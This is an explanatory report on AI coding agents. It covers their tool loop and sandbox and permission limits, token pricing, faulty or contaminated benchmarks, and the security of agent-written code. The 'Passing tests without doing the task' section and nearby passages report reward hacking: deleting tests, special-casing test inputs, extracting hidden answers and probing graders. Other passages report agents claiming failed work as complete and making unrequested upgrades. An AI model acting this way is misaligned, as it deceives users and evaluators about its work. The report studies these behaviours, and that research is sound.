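# AI coding agents that edit whole projects: what they can be trusted with, how they are priced, and how their changes are reviewed

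## How a coding agent edits a project and what is metered

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing and running a software project's code. The model produces text a piece at a time, and the tools turn some of that text into action. A person can therefore ask in ordinary English for a change to a whole project and get back edited files instead of advice. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a survey of 129,134 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, dates the emergence of coding agents as a category of tool to the first half of 2025. It estimated from the traces agents leave in project records that between 15.85% and 22.60% of those projects had adopted one. The estimate depends on agents signing their work, and users can turn the signature off.

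GitHub's own figures suggest fast growth since then. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026), which summarizes GitHub's October 2026 annual report, reports that agents start more than 40% of pull requests, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a project, submitted for review.

The main products in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and GitHub Copilot. These are the top five in a ranking by the technology site Windows Report, as reported in Mynavi News' *2026年注目のAIコーディングツールTOP5、総合1位はClaude Code* (2026). Quick Online Tips' *8 Best AI Tools for Coding* (2026) adds JetBrains AI, Replit and Amazon's Kiro. Both articles are buyers' guides, so they show which products are on sale more reliably than how well those products work.

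### One task through the loop

An imaginary online shop stores each customer's address in a data field called "addr", which thirty files use. The owners are about to add a billing address, so they want to rename the old field "shipping_address". A search-and-replace would update most of the code correctly but break some of it, because "addr" means a network address in two other files, and in one file it is a label that a delivery company's computers require.

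When a user types a one-sentence request, the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits, first assembles a much longer prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what this prompt contains in OpenAI's Codex: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a statement of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing notes from the user, the current folder, and finally the user's request.

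The model can respond with a message for the user, which ends the loop, or with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The first tool call here would probably be a search for "addr". The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model now has a list of files and can call a tool to read them. It may then draw up a plan. Codex has a tool for keeping a plan up to date, and Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without changing the source files. The agent then edits the files one after another.

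Next the agent runs the test suite, a set of small programs that run the project's code and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose two tests fail. The harness returns the error text, which shows that the delivery company's label has changed along with everything else. The model asks for that file, puts the old label back and runs the suite again, and every test passes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that the phases blend into one another.

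The loop stops when the model's response contains no further tool call, but nothing in the basic loop establishes that the job is done. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Suppose the shop also has an untested script that builds a monthly sales report and assembles the name "addr" from two shorter pieces of text. The search misses the script, the test suite passes, the agent reports success, and the sales report breaks at the end of the month.

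In many projects a person still decides whether to accept the agent's changes. The agent saves its edits on a branch, a separate line of the project's history, and opens a pull request that shows each changed line next to the old one. A review bot, usually also a language model, may comment first. A maintainer, someone with authority over what goes into the project, then merges the pull request into the main code or sends it back.

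### Limits on memory and on action

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one request, counting both input and output. Thirty files, a few long error messages and a record of every command can fill a good part of it. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items. Claude Code does something similar, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. If the shop's owner had said at the start to leave the delivery label alone, that instruction could be lost halfway through the job. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file, which the harness loads at the start of every session.

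Other limits concern what the agent can do to the machine. In Codex, OpenAI separates the sandbox, which sets what the agent is technically able to do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network (by default it can't), from the approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only the tool that Codex itself provides for running commands, so tools that users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

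Under the cautious settings that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes, every file write and every command triggers a permission prompt, which asks the user for approval. Renaming a field in thirty files could therefore mean thirty or more interruptions, so the user can't start the job and walk away. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default. In this mode, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes, a classifier checks each tool call and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval.

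Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a bad rename in the project's files is easy to undo. The snapshots do not cover remote systems. If the agent also renamed the column in the shop's live database, rewinding the files would restore the old name in the code but not in the database, and every page that reads an address would fail.

### From completion to many agents at once

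Agents are among the more autonomous AI coding tools, and a single product often includes several kinds. The oldest kind is completion, which proposes the next line or block while the programmer types. With chat, the programmer asks a question in a side panel and uses whatever seems helpful in the reply. In both cases, a person decides on each change before it enters the project.

A supervised agent edits the files itself, usually on the programmer's own computer, and hands back control after each request. In *Loop engineering*'s example of a "like" button, the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and shows the user the result, and the user then directs the next round. The user can also interrupt, so a programmer watching the rename might notice the delivery label in the third file and stop the agent before it reached the fourth.

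With a background agent, that chance mostly disappears, and the reviewer may first see the rename as thirty changed files at once. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works in a temporary environment away from the programmer's machine. A person assigns it a task, such as a bug report, and it researches the project, changes code on a branch and can open a pull request. It is confined to one branch of one project, opens exactly one pull request per task, and stops after 59 minutes even if it hasn't finished. A schedule or an event can also start it, so a job may begin without anyone assigning it.

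Some programmers run many agents in parallel. Codex and Antigravity can both divide work among agents, according to Mynavi News, and Claude Code sessions can run side by side when each has its own copy of the files. GitHub provides a control page for switching between sessions and checking their progress. The programmer's role is then closer to assigning work than to writing code, and if five agents finish in the same hour, somebody has five pull requests to read.

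### What the meter counts

Vendors charge for completion differently from the rest. GitHub does not meter completions on paid Copilot plans, according to its *How model pricing works*. Quick Online Tips reports that chat, agent work and code review all use AI credits, GitHub's billing unit, worth one US cent each. GitHub (2026) said it introduced metered pricing that June because a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost the user the same under the old scheme.

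The underlying unit is the token, a short piece of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average 10-kilobyte web page at about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. The model receives input tokens and generates output tokens. Cached tokens are text that the provider has stored from an earlier request and can reuse at a lower price.

Most people would guess that an agent's bill depends on how much code it writes. In a long session the input can matter far more, because the harness sends the entire conversation again with every request. Call each request to the model a turn. (Bolin uses the word differently, for everything between one message from the user and the next.) Let C be the number of tokens in the starting prompt, and let d be the number that each turn adds, through the model's own output and the results of its tool calls. The first turn sends C tokens, the second C +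 d, the third C + 2d, and turn number k sends C + (k − 1)d. Over N turns the total input is

N·C + d·N(N − 1)/2.

The first part grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. Suppose the starting prompt is 20,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000. After 50 turns, the first part is 1 million tokens and the second is 2.45 million, for a total of 3.45 million input tokens. The final prompt is only 118,000 tokens long, so the harness has sent each token in it about 29 times on average. A 100-turn session uses 11.9 million input tokens, about 3.4 times as many for twice the turns.

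Caching removes most of this cost. The table below prices both sessions at Anthropic's November 2026 list rates for Claude Opus 5.5, which were $4 per million tokens of ordinary input, $5 per million written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. The rates are illustrative. The cached row also assumes a perfect cache, in which the agent writes each token once and reads it back on every later turn.

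| | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Total input tokens | 3.45 million | 11.9 million |
| Distinct tokens among them | 118,000 | 218,000 |
| Input cost without caching | $13.80 | $47.60 |
| Input cost with caching | $1.26 | $3.43 |

Output tokens add to the cost. If the model generates 500 of the 2,000 new tokens in each turn, the shorter session produces 25,000 output tokens, which add 50 cents in either case at $20 per million.

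Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of running the model grow linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. The bill still has a quadratic part, charged at a twentieth of the uncached price, so doubling the length of a session multiplies the input cost with caching by about 2.7.

Real caches also miss. A hit requires the new prompt to begin with exactly the same text as an earlier one, so changing the model or the set of tools mid-session can cause a miss. An early version of Codex had misses simply because it listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order. Cache entries also expire, and the cheaper of Anthropic's two kinds lasts five minutes. On the fiftieth turn of the example, the input costs about 3 cents if the cache is intact. If the cache has expired while the user was away, it costs 59 cents, nearly half the cost of the whole session with a perfect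 cache.

A failed attempt costs more early in a session than late. If a command on turn 10 prints 10,000 tokens of error messages, the harness resends them on each of the 40 remaining turns, which adds 400,000 input tokens, or $1.60 without caching and about 13 cents with it. Splitting a job into shorter sessions reduces how much is resent. Two fresh 50-turn sessions use 6.9 million input tokens in total, compared with 11.9 million for one 100-turn session, though rereading files in the second session may offset some of the saving. Compaction also shortens the prompt, at the risk of losing instructions. Some models become more expensive per token as the prompt grows. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, GitHub doubles the input rate once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, which would happen on turn 128 in the example.

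The formula assumes that every turn adds the same amount, which real sessions won't do, but it is still useful for checking vendors' examples. Anthropic's price page lists an hour of coding with Opus 5.5 at 58 cents without caching, assuming 50,000 input tokens in total. The agent in the example above passes 50,000 input tokens on its third turn.

The rename costs more than the model's bill. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) also counts test runs, security scans, reviewers' attention and rework. The review may be billed separately too. GitHub estimates that its review bot uses about $1.50 of credits per pull request at the middle of its three effort settings, a little more than the cached input costs for the 50-turn session.

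The shop's owners therefore need to find out three things before they hand over the job. The first is trust, meaning how often an agent that reports success has renamed the field everywhere it should and nowhere else, and which tasks are too dangerous to give it at all. The second is price, meaning what the work costs under metered billing and how metering changes what agents and their users do. The third is oversight, meaning whether permission prompts, sandboxes, review bots or a tired maintainer with thirty files to read would have caught the broken sales report.

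## Benchmarks and audits of benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. Vendors quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and the shop's owners would probably look at those scores first to judge whether an agent could handle their rename. The scores have climbed steeply since 2024, but they are harder to interpret than they look because many of the tasks turned out to be faulty and maintainers rejected many of the changes that passed.

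### How a SWE-bench task works

The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench, which dates from 2023. Each task comes from a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) that the project's programmers have since resolved. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects. More than half come from Django, a toolkit for building websites (850 tasks), and SymPy, an algebra library (386).

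OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the marking works and gives several examples. In one Django task, the login code queries the database even when there is no username. The agent receives the issue text and a snapshot of Django from before the fix, and has to find and change the right function. The human programmer's fix added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

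Hidden tests decide the score. Some fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue. Others pass before and after the fix and check for damage to unrelated features. The agent passes the task only if every test passes, and nobody reads its code. A pass therefore means the change works in the cases the project's programmers thought to test when they wrote their own fix.

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard benchmark in model announcements. Its tasks are small compared with the shop's rename, which touches thirty files. In a sample of 95, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

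### Scores since 2025

In early 2025 the best models resolved 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to METR. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

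Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks to carry out by typing commands into a terminal, has gone through several versions for similar reasons. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), published by the model-testing company Vals AI, reports a score of 87.64% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Vals AI no longer runs that version on new models. Version 3.0 was much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4% of its trials and Claude Fable 5 passed 33.8%.

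Version 4.0 followed in August 2026. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, ranks Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro first on its leaderboard at 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. These results are recent, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Changes to the benchmark may explain part of the jump from 34% to 67%, so the jump does not show that ability doubled. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks, removed eight and gave agents a flat eight hours for each one. Such repairs alone can change scores substantially. When Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1%, although the model and product were the same.

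### Maintainers' verdicts on passing changes

METR's March 2026 study is the most direct check on whether maintainers would accept code that passes SWE-bench. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They either accepted each one or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. The main analysis uses the maintainers' decisions only for pull requests that had passed the automated tests, and counts the rest as rejected.

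Reviewers disagree with one another, so to measure how strict the four maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided every agent's merge rate by 68%, so an agent with a 34% merge rate would score 50%.

On that adjusted scale, maintainers' merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but a single maintainer judged all the pytest changes, so the pytest figure may partly reflect that person's standards.

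Some rejections concerned code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious because the change broke something else or didn't fix the problem, even though the tests had passed. The mix of reasons shifted with newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't fix the problem. More of the complaints about Claude Opus 4 concerned only quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved on quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on quality.

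The five models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the study did not test the agents on sale now. METR notes that each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. It does not claim the agents were incapable of passing review, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. METR made some allowances for the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests and by removing stray debugging files. Other conditions may have disadvantaged the agents, since the maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks and may have recognized some of the human patches.

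METR also found that models improved more slowly when judged by maintainers' decisions than by test scores, by 9.6 points a year. This result weakens when the sample includes only the models that led the field at release. The evidence that a gap exists between the two measures is much stronger than the evidence that it is widening.

### Faulty tests

METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any change that failed the tests. It checked failing changes for 27 issues and found only one issue with a valid change that maintainers would have accepted. OpenAI found that wrongful rejections of valid changes by tests were far more common among the tasks its own model kept failing.

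In OpenAI's February 2026 audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of these 138 tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the full benchmark.

More than a third of the audited tasks had tests that required details of one specific solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentions, so an agent that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three, so an agent that fixes only the described bug also fails.

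An agent that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because its training data included the tasks or their solutions, a problem known as contamination. On a Django task whose tests require an "edit_only" parameter, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added that parameter around version 4.1.

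OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Some benchmark builders try to prevent this. Snorkel AI, a data company, notes that Terminal-Bench's public site carries a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks the data as off limits for training. The string works only if developers filter out data that contains it.

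In a July 2026 audit, OpenAI found SWE-Bench Pro little better, estimating that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 tasks for review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Nobody gave the unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

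This time the auditors also found many tests that were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. The February audit was unlikely to find many such faults because it started from tasks that a model had failed, and models tend to pass tasks with lenient tests.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points to a model's score. A model that scores 80.3% must have got at least 10 of those points from broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so an independent audit would be more credible, but the examples it published from SWE-bench Verified are specific enough for anyone to check.

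These findings could also mean that the true gap in METR's study is somewhat smaller than 24 points. If the tests rejected more good work than METR's small check suggested, maintainers would have accepted some of the changes METR counted as failures.

### Work on whole projects

Newer benchmarks use tasks closer to what people now ask of agents. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 tasks, each estimated to take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to write a compiler for the C language, which the graders compare with an established compiler on 896 tests. Another is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, in a different programming language. The agents had two to ten hours per task.

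None of the 13 combinations of model and harness succeeded more than 30% of the time, over 1,300 runs in total. The models date from the first half of 2026. Desai and colleagues examined 526 failures in detail and attributed 42% to code that didn't work and 31% to running out of time. Signs of weak checking appeared in 524 of the 526, which suggests that the agent could have found the fault before submitting its work if it had written better tests.

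Their records also suggest that the loss of detail in compaction is a concern. In one harness, all 71 runs in which the conversation was summarized failed, while 8.9% of the others succeeded. Harder tasks probably need more summarizing, so the summaries may not explain all of the difference.

The shop's rename is a refactoring, a change to the structure of code that should not alter its behavior. The closest match is *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), which gives agents 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests on the same codebase. Each request after the first starts from the code the agent left behind. In 13 of the tasks, the agent moves an old application in stages to newer versions of the software it runs on, while keeping its behavior the same. The graders replay recordings of the original application's responses and check that the updated one responds the same way, apart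 from documented changes.

Agents completed those migration chains in 13.9% of runs, averaged over nine models, and the best two models completed them in 19.2%. Over all 69 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its runs (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 25.7%). On 38 of the tasks, no model succeeded in any of its four attempts.

The marking is strict because one failed step fails the whole chain, and Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the individual steps. If each step independently had that chance of success, an agent would complete an eight-step chain only about 1% of the time (0.568⁸). The actual rate is far higher because successes cluster. Over all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Some of this gap could come from earlier failures breaking later steps, and some from certain tasks being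 hard throughout. Zeng and colleagues did not run later steps from a clean starting point, which would have separated the two effects.

Their analysis of how agents stop is the most useful part for deciding whether to trust a finished job. Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of all failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no problem. Steps with such clean reports still failed 57% of the time, hardly better than the 65% failure rate for all steps. Opus 5.5 did better, but 26% of its clean reports were wrong.

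The agents mostly checked their work against their own expectations. On a task about laying out web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the sizes of one kind of element wrong. That kind of element was covered by two public tests and 22 hidden ones. In a migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In another run, an agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid it. The shop's broken sales report is the same sort of fault, and running the report before and after the rename would expose it.

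### Passing tests without doing the task

Tests only approximate what the user wants, so an agent can sometimes pass them without doing what the user wants. When a change to the delivery label breaks two of the shop's tests, the agent could restore the label, delete the two tests, or add code that returns the old label only for the sample order used in the tests. The suite passes in all three cases, but researchers call the last two reward hacking.

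Desai and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs for signs of reward hacking. In 13.8% of the runs the agent took at least one step toward a shortcut, such as probing the grader, and in 10.2% it submitted work with a deliberate bypass. The graders caught every bypass that the audit identified. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The harness also seems to matter. Reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in an open-source harness and 24% in OpenAI's Codex. All these rates are minimums, because an agent that quietly tuned its code to the visible tests would leave no trace in a transcript.

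In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that quieter kind with 30 tasks, ranging from a small file reader to a whole operating-system kernel. Each task has visible tests that try features one at a time and hidden tests that combine them. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking. That seems too strong, because an honest programmer can also write two features that work separately and fail together. The distinction hardly matters to a shop using an agent, because the shop has only visible tests, and nearly every agent can pass all of those even when its features fail together.

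Cheating can also make a score almost meaningless, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon. It gives the model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used trial submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon under three ways of scoring the cheating:

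| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The same runs of the same model produce figures ranging from more than a working day to nearly seven weeks of full-time work, depending on how attempts that involved cheating are scored. None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting these attempts as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes the data on several of the longest tasks, which determine where the curve crosses 50%. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication,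 though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Benchmark builders have responded by trying to cheat their own graders. Zeng and colleagues wrote a program that appeared to make an encryption function 194 times faster by storing the answers to repeated inputs. The reference solution made it 38 times faster. They now change the inputs on every timed call.

### What fixed tasks leave out

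Fixed tasks are good for comparisons because every model faces the same problems under the same marking. Anyone with the money can also repeat the test, although a full round of SWE-Marathon costs tens of thousands of dollars. Comparisons are cleanest when one group runs every model in one harness, as SWE-bench's organizers did in the February 2026 run that Willison describes. Vendors' own figures deserve more caution. TecAdmin reports a score of 69.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierSWE v2, another benchmark of very long tasks, but the figure comes from Anthropic's own table.

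How high a model scores on one kind of work is a poor guide to how high it will score on another. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 87.64% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 18.5% on the chains in Multi-step SWE, and neither number measures its general success rate at programming. Private code adds more uncertainty. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tests on codebases licensed from other firms, where contamination is much less likely. The best result was 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1, but there were only ten tasks, so one unusually hard or easy task could move that figure by several points.

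Benchmarks also start with a clear task and end once the tests have run. Bhati points out that a company's work starts earlier, with incomplete requirements, and ends later, after deployment and maintenance. The shop's owners might discover halfway through that they want two billing addresses per customer, but no SWE-bench task includes a user who changes the requirements. Passing the tests also doesn't show that the code is secure, that a real project would merge it, or that the work was worth the cost of the tokens.

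Finally, most benchmarks run the agent in a container, a sealed environment with no customers, and grade only the final result. In SWE-Marathon, the commands an agent runs along the way don't affect its score. An agent that wiped a database and rebuilt it from sample data could still pass.

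## Security tests of agent-written code

The hidden tests in most coding benchmarks check only whether a change works. Finding security flaws requires different tests, because a feature can work for every ordinary user and still give an attacker a way in.

Suppose the shop's owners ask an agent for a page where visitors can search the products by brand. The simplest code pastes whatever the visitor types into a database query, between two quotation marks. A test searches for "Adidas", gets the right list of shoes and passes. When a visitor searches for "Levi's", the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and the leftover "s" as part of the command. That search only produces an error message, but an attacker could type text that runs as a command to read or delete customer records. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of database queries. The usual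 fix is to send the brand name to the database separately from the command, but the Adidas test passes with or without it.

### How often working code is also secure

The largest recent test of this gap is *Last Secure Code Benchmark* by Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026). They took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and removed the flawed code from each project. Each vulnerability gives three tasks, 450 in total, in which the agent has to write one function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the code should do but never mention security. Hidden functional tests check that the code works, and hidden security tests try a known attack on the running program.

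Wu and colleagues ran six agents on models from mid-2026. They reran four of the agents with one extra sentence in the prompt, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
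| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not run |

On the SQL injection tasks, 81.9% of all attempts worked and 19.4% were also secure. A single choice often determines whether working code is also secure. In one task the agents had to rebuild code that attaches storage drives by running a system command. All six versions passed the functional tests. Four sent each part of the command separately, but Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 pasted stored text into one long command. This is the same mistake as in the brand search.

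More testing by the agent doesn't necessarily make its code more secure. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks for a feature that imports settings from an uploaded file, and found and fixed a problem with damaged files, but none of its checks used a malicious file. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

These rates don't apply to ordinary programming work because every task involves code that once had a serious flaw, and Wu and colleagues favored large projects and large fixes when choosing vulnerabilities from public records. Several of the researchers also work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and instructions, which is a possible conflict of interest. Qwen3.8-Max finished third of the six on security, so any advantage was probably small.

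How often agents wrote secure code depended heavily on the kind of flaw. They did best on memory safety, where the defense is usually a short check next to the code in question, and 34.3% of attempts on those tasks produced code that worked and was secure. The figure was 0.7% for flaws that expose private information and 2.4% for flaws that let an outsider choose what the server fetches, and the reminder barely helped with either kind. In one of these tasks, the server reads a file from an address that the user supplies, and the real fix was to refuse files outside one folder. No agent added that rule, but the instructions didn't specify which files were off limits, so a human programmer with the same instructions might have missed it too.

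Results were similar for models from 2025 on an older benchmark, SusVibes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 186 tasks, each based on a feature of an open-source Python project that a human programmer first wrote with a vulnerability and someone later fixed. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent harness produced working code most often, for 57.0% of the tasks, but its code both worked and was secure for 11.8%. No combination of model and harness produced working, secure code for more than 12.9% of the tasks.

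In one failure, the agent's code for Django's password check returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version deliberately takes about the same time in every case. An attacker could use the difference in response time to work out which usernames exist. Returning early is normally good practice, and it was the correct fix in the Django task from SWE-bench described earlier.

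Extra instructions helped less here than in the 2026 study. The prompt that produced the 11.8% score already included a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid, the combined score rose to 15.1%, or about six more tasks out of 186. When they asked it to list the likely risks itself before starting, the score rose to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell to 50.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement of more than 20 points in the table may mean that newer models respond better to such requests, but the two studies used different tasks and starting prompts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved.

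Security seems to have improved more slowly than function. About 21% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions in SusVibes were secure, compared with about 28% for the two leading models in the 2026 benchmark, which produced working code for far more tasks. That comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but SusVibes also tested two generations of Google's models on the same tasks. In a harness called OpenHands, Gemini 3 Pro produced working code for 50.5% of the tasks, up from 19.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the share of tasks with code that both worked and was secure rose only from 8.1% to 10.8%. In another harness, SWE-agent, both figures roughly doubled.

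### Flaws copied from nearby code

An agent reads much of a project before it writes anything, and some of what it reads will be flawed. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy those flaws. They gave the agent the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in the security of the existing code.

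The more realistic experiment used 20 tasks from five established C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg. The agent had to fill in a missing piece of code, and similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. GPT-5.6 Sol's code was secure in 91% of runs when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across five models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026 and the newest models in any of these studies, were among the five, and both showed the gap.

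In these figures, code counts as "secure" if the project builds and one known harmful input doesn't crash it. Nobody tested whether the new code did its job in other respects. The tasks came only from places where similar code existed elsewhere, so the average gap would probably be smaller for a random change.

The other experiment did test whether the code worked. Agents wrote 96 small web applications in a folder that was either empty or contained finished, unrelated applications. The share of new applications that were both working and secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the existing applications were insecure, and rose by 4.4 when they were secure. The agents mostly copied flaws that were relevant to the task. If the shop's older pages store passwords insecurely, an agent that adds a login page may well do the same, but its code is unlikely to be insecure throughout.

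Prompts changed how much the agents copied. In the C and C++ tasks, telling them to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap to 39–55 points, depending on the model. Developers have reason to give that instruction, because maintainers in METR's study rejected some changes for ignoring a project's conventions. With a warning about bugs in existing code or a general reminder about security, the gap was still 11–32 points.

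Sun and colleagues also took the vulnerable solutions from three of the models and asked the agent that wrote each one whether it contained any bugs. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. They seldom mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a warning in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Asking for a review after the work is done therefore looks like an easy precaution. But the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so their results don't show how often an agent would raise false alarms about sound code, which somebody would have to investigate.

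### Agents compared with human programmers

None of these tests shows that agents write less secure code than people do. SusVibes can't show this because it includes a feature only if a human programmer's first version of it was insecure.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared GitHub pull requests made by five agents and by people between December 2024 and July 2025. A program searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code or database queries assembled from pieces of text. It found at least one pattern in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Much of the difference came from passwords and similar secrets, which appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones.

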